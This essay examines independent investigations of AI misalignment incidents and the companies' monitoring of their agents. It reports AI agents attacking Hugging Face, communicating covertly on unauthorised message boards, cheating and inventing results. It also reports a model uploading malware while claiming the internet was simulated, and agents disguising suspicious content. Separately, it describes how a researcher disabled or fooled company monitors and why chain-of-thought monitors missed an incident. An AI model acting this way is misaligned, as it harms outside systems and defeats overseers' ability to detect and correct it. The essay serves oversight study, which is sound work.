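OpenAI gave the investigators much of what they needed to establish what happened, but little that could explain why, so the public depends on the company for the explanation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. This admission is plausible and rather damaging, but the investigators could not check it under the terms of their investigation.

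Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "a strong precedent for future independent investigations of misalignment incidents". They praise OpenAI for bringing in outsiders during its own inquiry, answering questions openly and supplying more data on request. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

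Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI, which had strong financial and institutional interests in the outcome, decided who would investigate and what they would see. It will also decide what to do about the findings. One of the forum's readers argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, and wanted AI investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States. Another reader defended OpenAI by pointing out that it had let the investigators return twice.

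The critics are right about independence, even though OpenAI seems to have cooperated well. The investigators' published report candidly describes the agents' misconduct at length and quotes their reasoning. OpenAI's own technical report contains almost no verbatim reasoning, as *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains, and it omits the exact prompt that the agents received, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. But a less cooperative company could have offered only two days and 80 transcripts, and the investigators would have had to accept those terms or decline to investigate. Cotra has herself said that the public should not have to rely on companies to invite investigators voluntarily. The European Commission's statutory right to access models could remove that dependence if it covers models still in testing.

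Anthropic has since offered METR better terms for investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during security tests. According to Anthropic, METR will have eight weeks, with a possible extension, and can read transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents. Anthropic employees may share confidential information with METR. These terms fix several weaknesses of the OpenAI investigation, but they too depend on the company's agreement.

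### When reading the reasoning gave the wrong answer

Anthropic first explained its incidents in July by saying the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and their chains of thought repeatedly described the real internet as simulated. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs from the model's own statements.

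It changed its mind after running experiments on the models, especially Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public repository:

- Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results that it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of them probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions.
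- Researchers restarted the model shortly before it committed itself to the upload and added stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took harmful actions about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from following its original route.
- When researchers interrupted the run to ask about real-world harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers. This rose to 27% when they described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read.

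The model's activations gave weak additional evidence that some of its statements expressed more confidence than it had internally. Anthropic now attributes the incident to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

The new explanation is better supported than the old one, though it still comes from Anthropic. The company is cautious about some of its methods, and it used language models to grade most of the results. It found no sign that Mythos 5 was knowingly misleading anyone in its reasoning.

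These experiments show how much OpenAI's investigators lost by being unable to run the main model. Their explanation of why agents joined the attack relies largely on what the agents wrote at the time. That explanation may well be correct, but Anthropic had also found its models' written reasons convincing at first.

The agreement with METR led Anthropic to find another incident before METR had reported anything. Anthropic's first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases of similar severity. Preparing records for an outsider can evidently make a company notice what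 it has overlooked. Similarly, foreign auditors seem to have improved their work once American inspectors could visit.

### An assessment of four companies

METR had obtained broader access before any of these incidents became public. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined the risk that agents working inside AI companies might act against the companies' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, such as how they used these models. The access included the models' chains of thought, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed.

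The report recorded 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Some broke out of test environments, some invented results, and some tried to hide what they had done. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the incidents came from published documents, private reports by the companies and METR's own tests. The figure therefore does not measure how common such behaviour is. A company that searches carefully and reports honestly will add more incidents than one that does neither.

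A METR researcher also spent several weeks at Anthropic with access to internal systems, playing a misbehaving AI agent to test the company's monitoring. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, the nearest human equivalent to a chain of thought. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat, because those models had to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks.

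That conclusion depended on technical information from the companies, which told METR that their best models could not reason at length without writing the reasoning down. An outsider would have struggled to establish this by querying the models. The finding was soon out of date, because four months later OpenAI reported a substantial fall in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra. An overseer who relies on a fact about a model's design needs the right to be told when the design changes.

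METR judged that agents could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation inside a company, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. Events at OpenAI are consistent with this. Agents there used unauthorised message boards from May to July and made little effort to hide this from people. OpenAI did not investigate seriously for two months, but found out quickly once it did.

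### What the companies' own monitors catch

OpenAI monitors the agents that write code for its staff. IT Brief UK, a trade publication, reports that the monitor receives the whole conversation, including the chain of thought, the agent's tool calls and their results. It passes only suspicious cases to human reviewers, which limits how much of their colleagues' work they read. In one case, an agent tried to disguise suspicious content before switching to an approach that followed the rules. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this, and rewriting them reduced similar incidents but did not eliminate them.

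This monitor misses less than 0.1% of the traffic from internal coding work, mostly in unusual or local set-ups. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a research environment, where no comparable monitor stopped them. An overseer told that a monitor covers 99.9% of activity should therefore ask which activity the company counted.

OpenAI's technical report argues that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the attack. The company had disabled some of them to measure the models' full abilities. The report also says that the company's current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both claims are believable because the agents wrote frankly about what they were doing, and the outside investigators thought that the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents'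 actions. But the terms of the outside investigation excluded a proper assessment of the safeguards. A company also knows what to look for when it tests a monitor on an attack that has already happened.

Anthropic ran the same kind of test on the three incidents it had studied in depth and reported a failure as well as successes:

| Monitor or filter | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that can block actions as they happen | Reliably caught the behaviour |
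| Cybersecurity filters from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Filters from its coding product's automatic mode | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

The last of these monitors missed the most worrying incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was a simulation. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* cites Anthropic data showing that one monitor flagged 1% of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it could not.

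Aether's experiments had found the same weakness in monitors that saw everything, but with misconduct the researchers had planted, whereas here it affected a real incident. The reasoning was still useful because it revealed the other two cases and helped Anthropic understand all three. A developer could run the monitor once with the reasoning and once without, and have a person review any run where the verdicts differ sharply.

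### Warnings that did not lead to action

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that it was not supposed to have.
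- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and found that agents were using a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that somebody had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI removed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its security tests two days later.
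- On 19 July, another alert led to the investigation that identified the agents as Hugging Face's attackers.

According to the same report, the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, though others in the company had known about it for weeks. As at Blue Bell, a right to request reports would have helped less than a rule that any sign of unauthorised communication between agents must go straight to the people in charge.

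OpenAI now plans to have automated monitors notify its safety, security and research staff within 30 minutes of a severe incident. If nobody can respond quickly enough, staff are expected to pause the activity. This should prevent alerts from going unanswered. But on 27 June staff responded, identified the cause and let the test continue, so OpenAI also needs to decide in advance which findings must stop a test.
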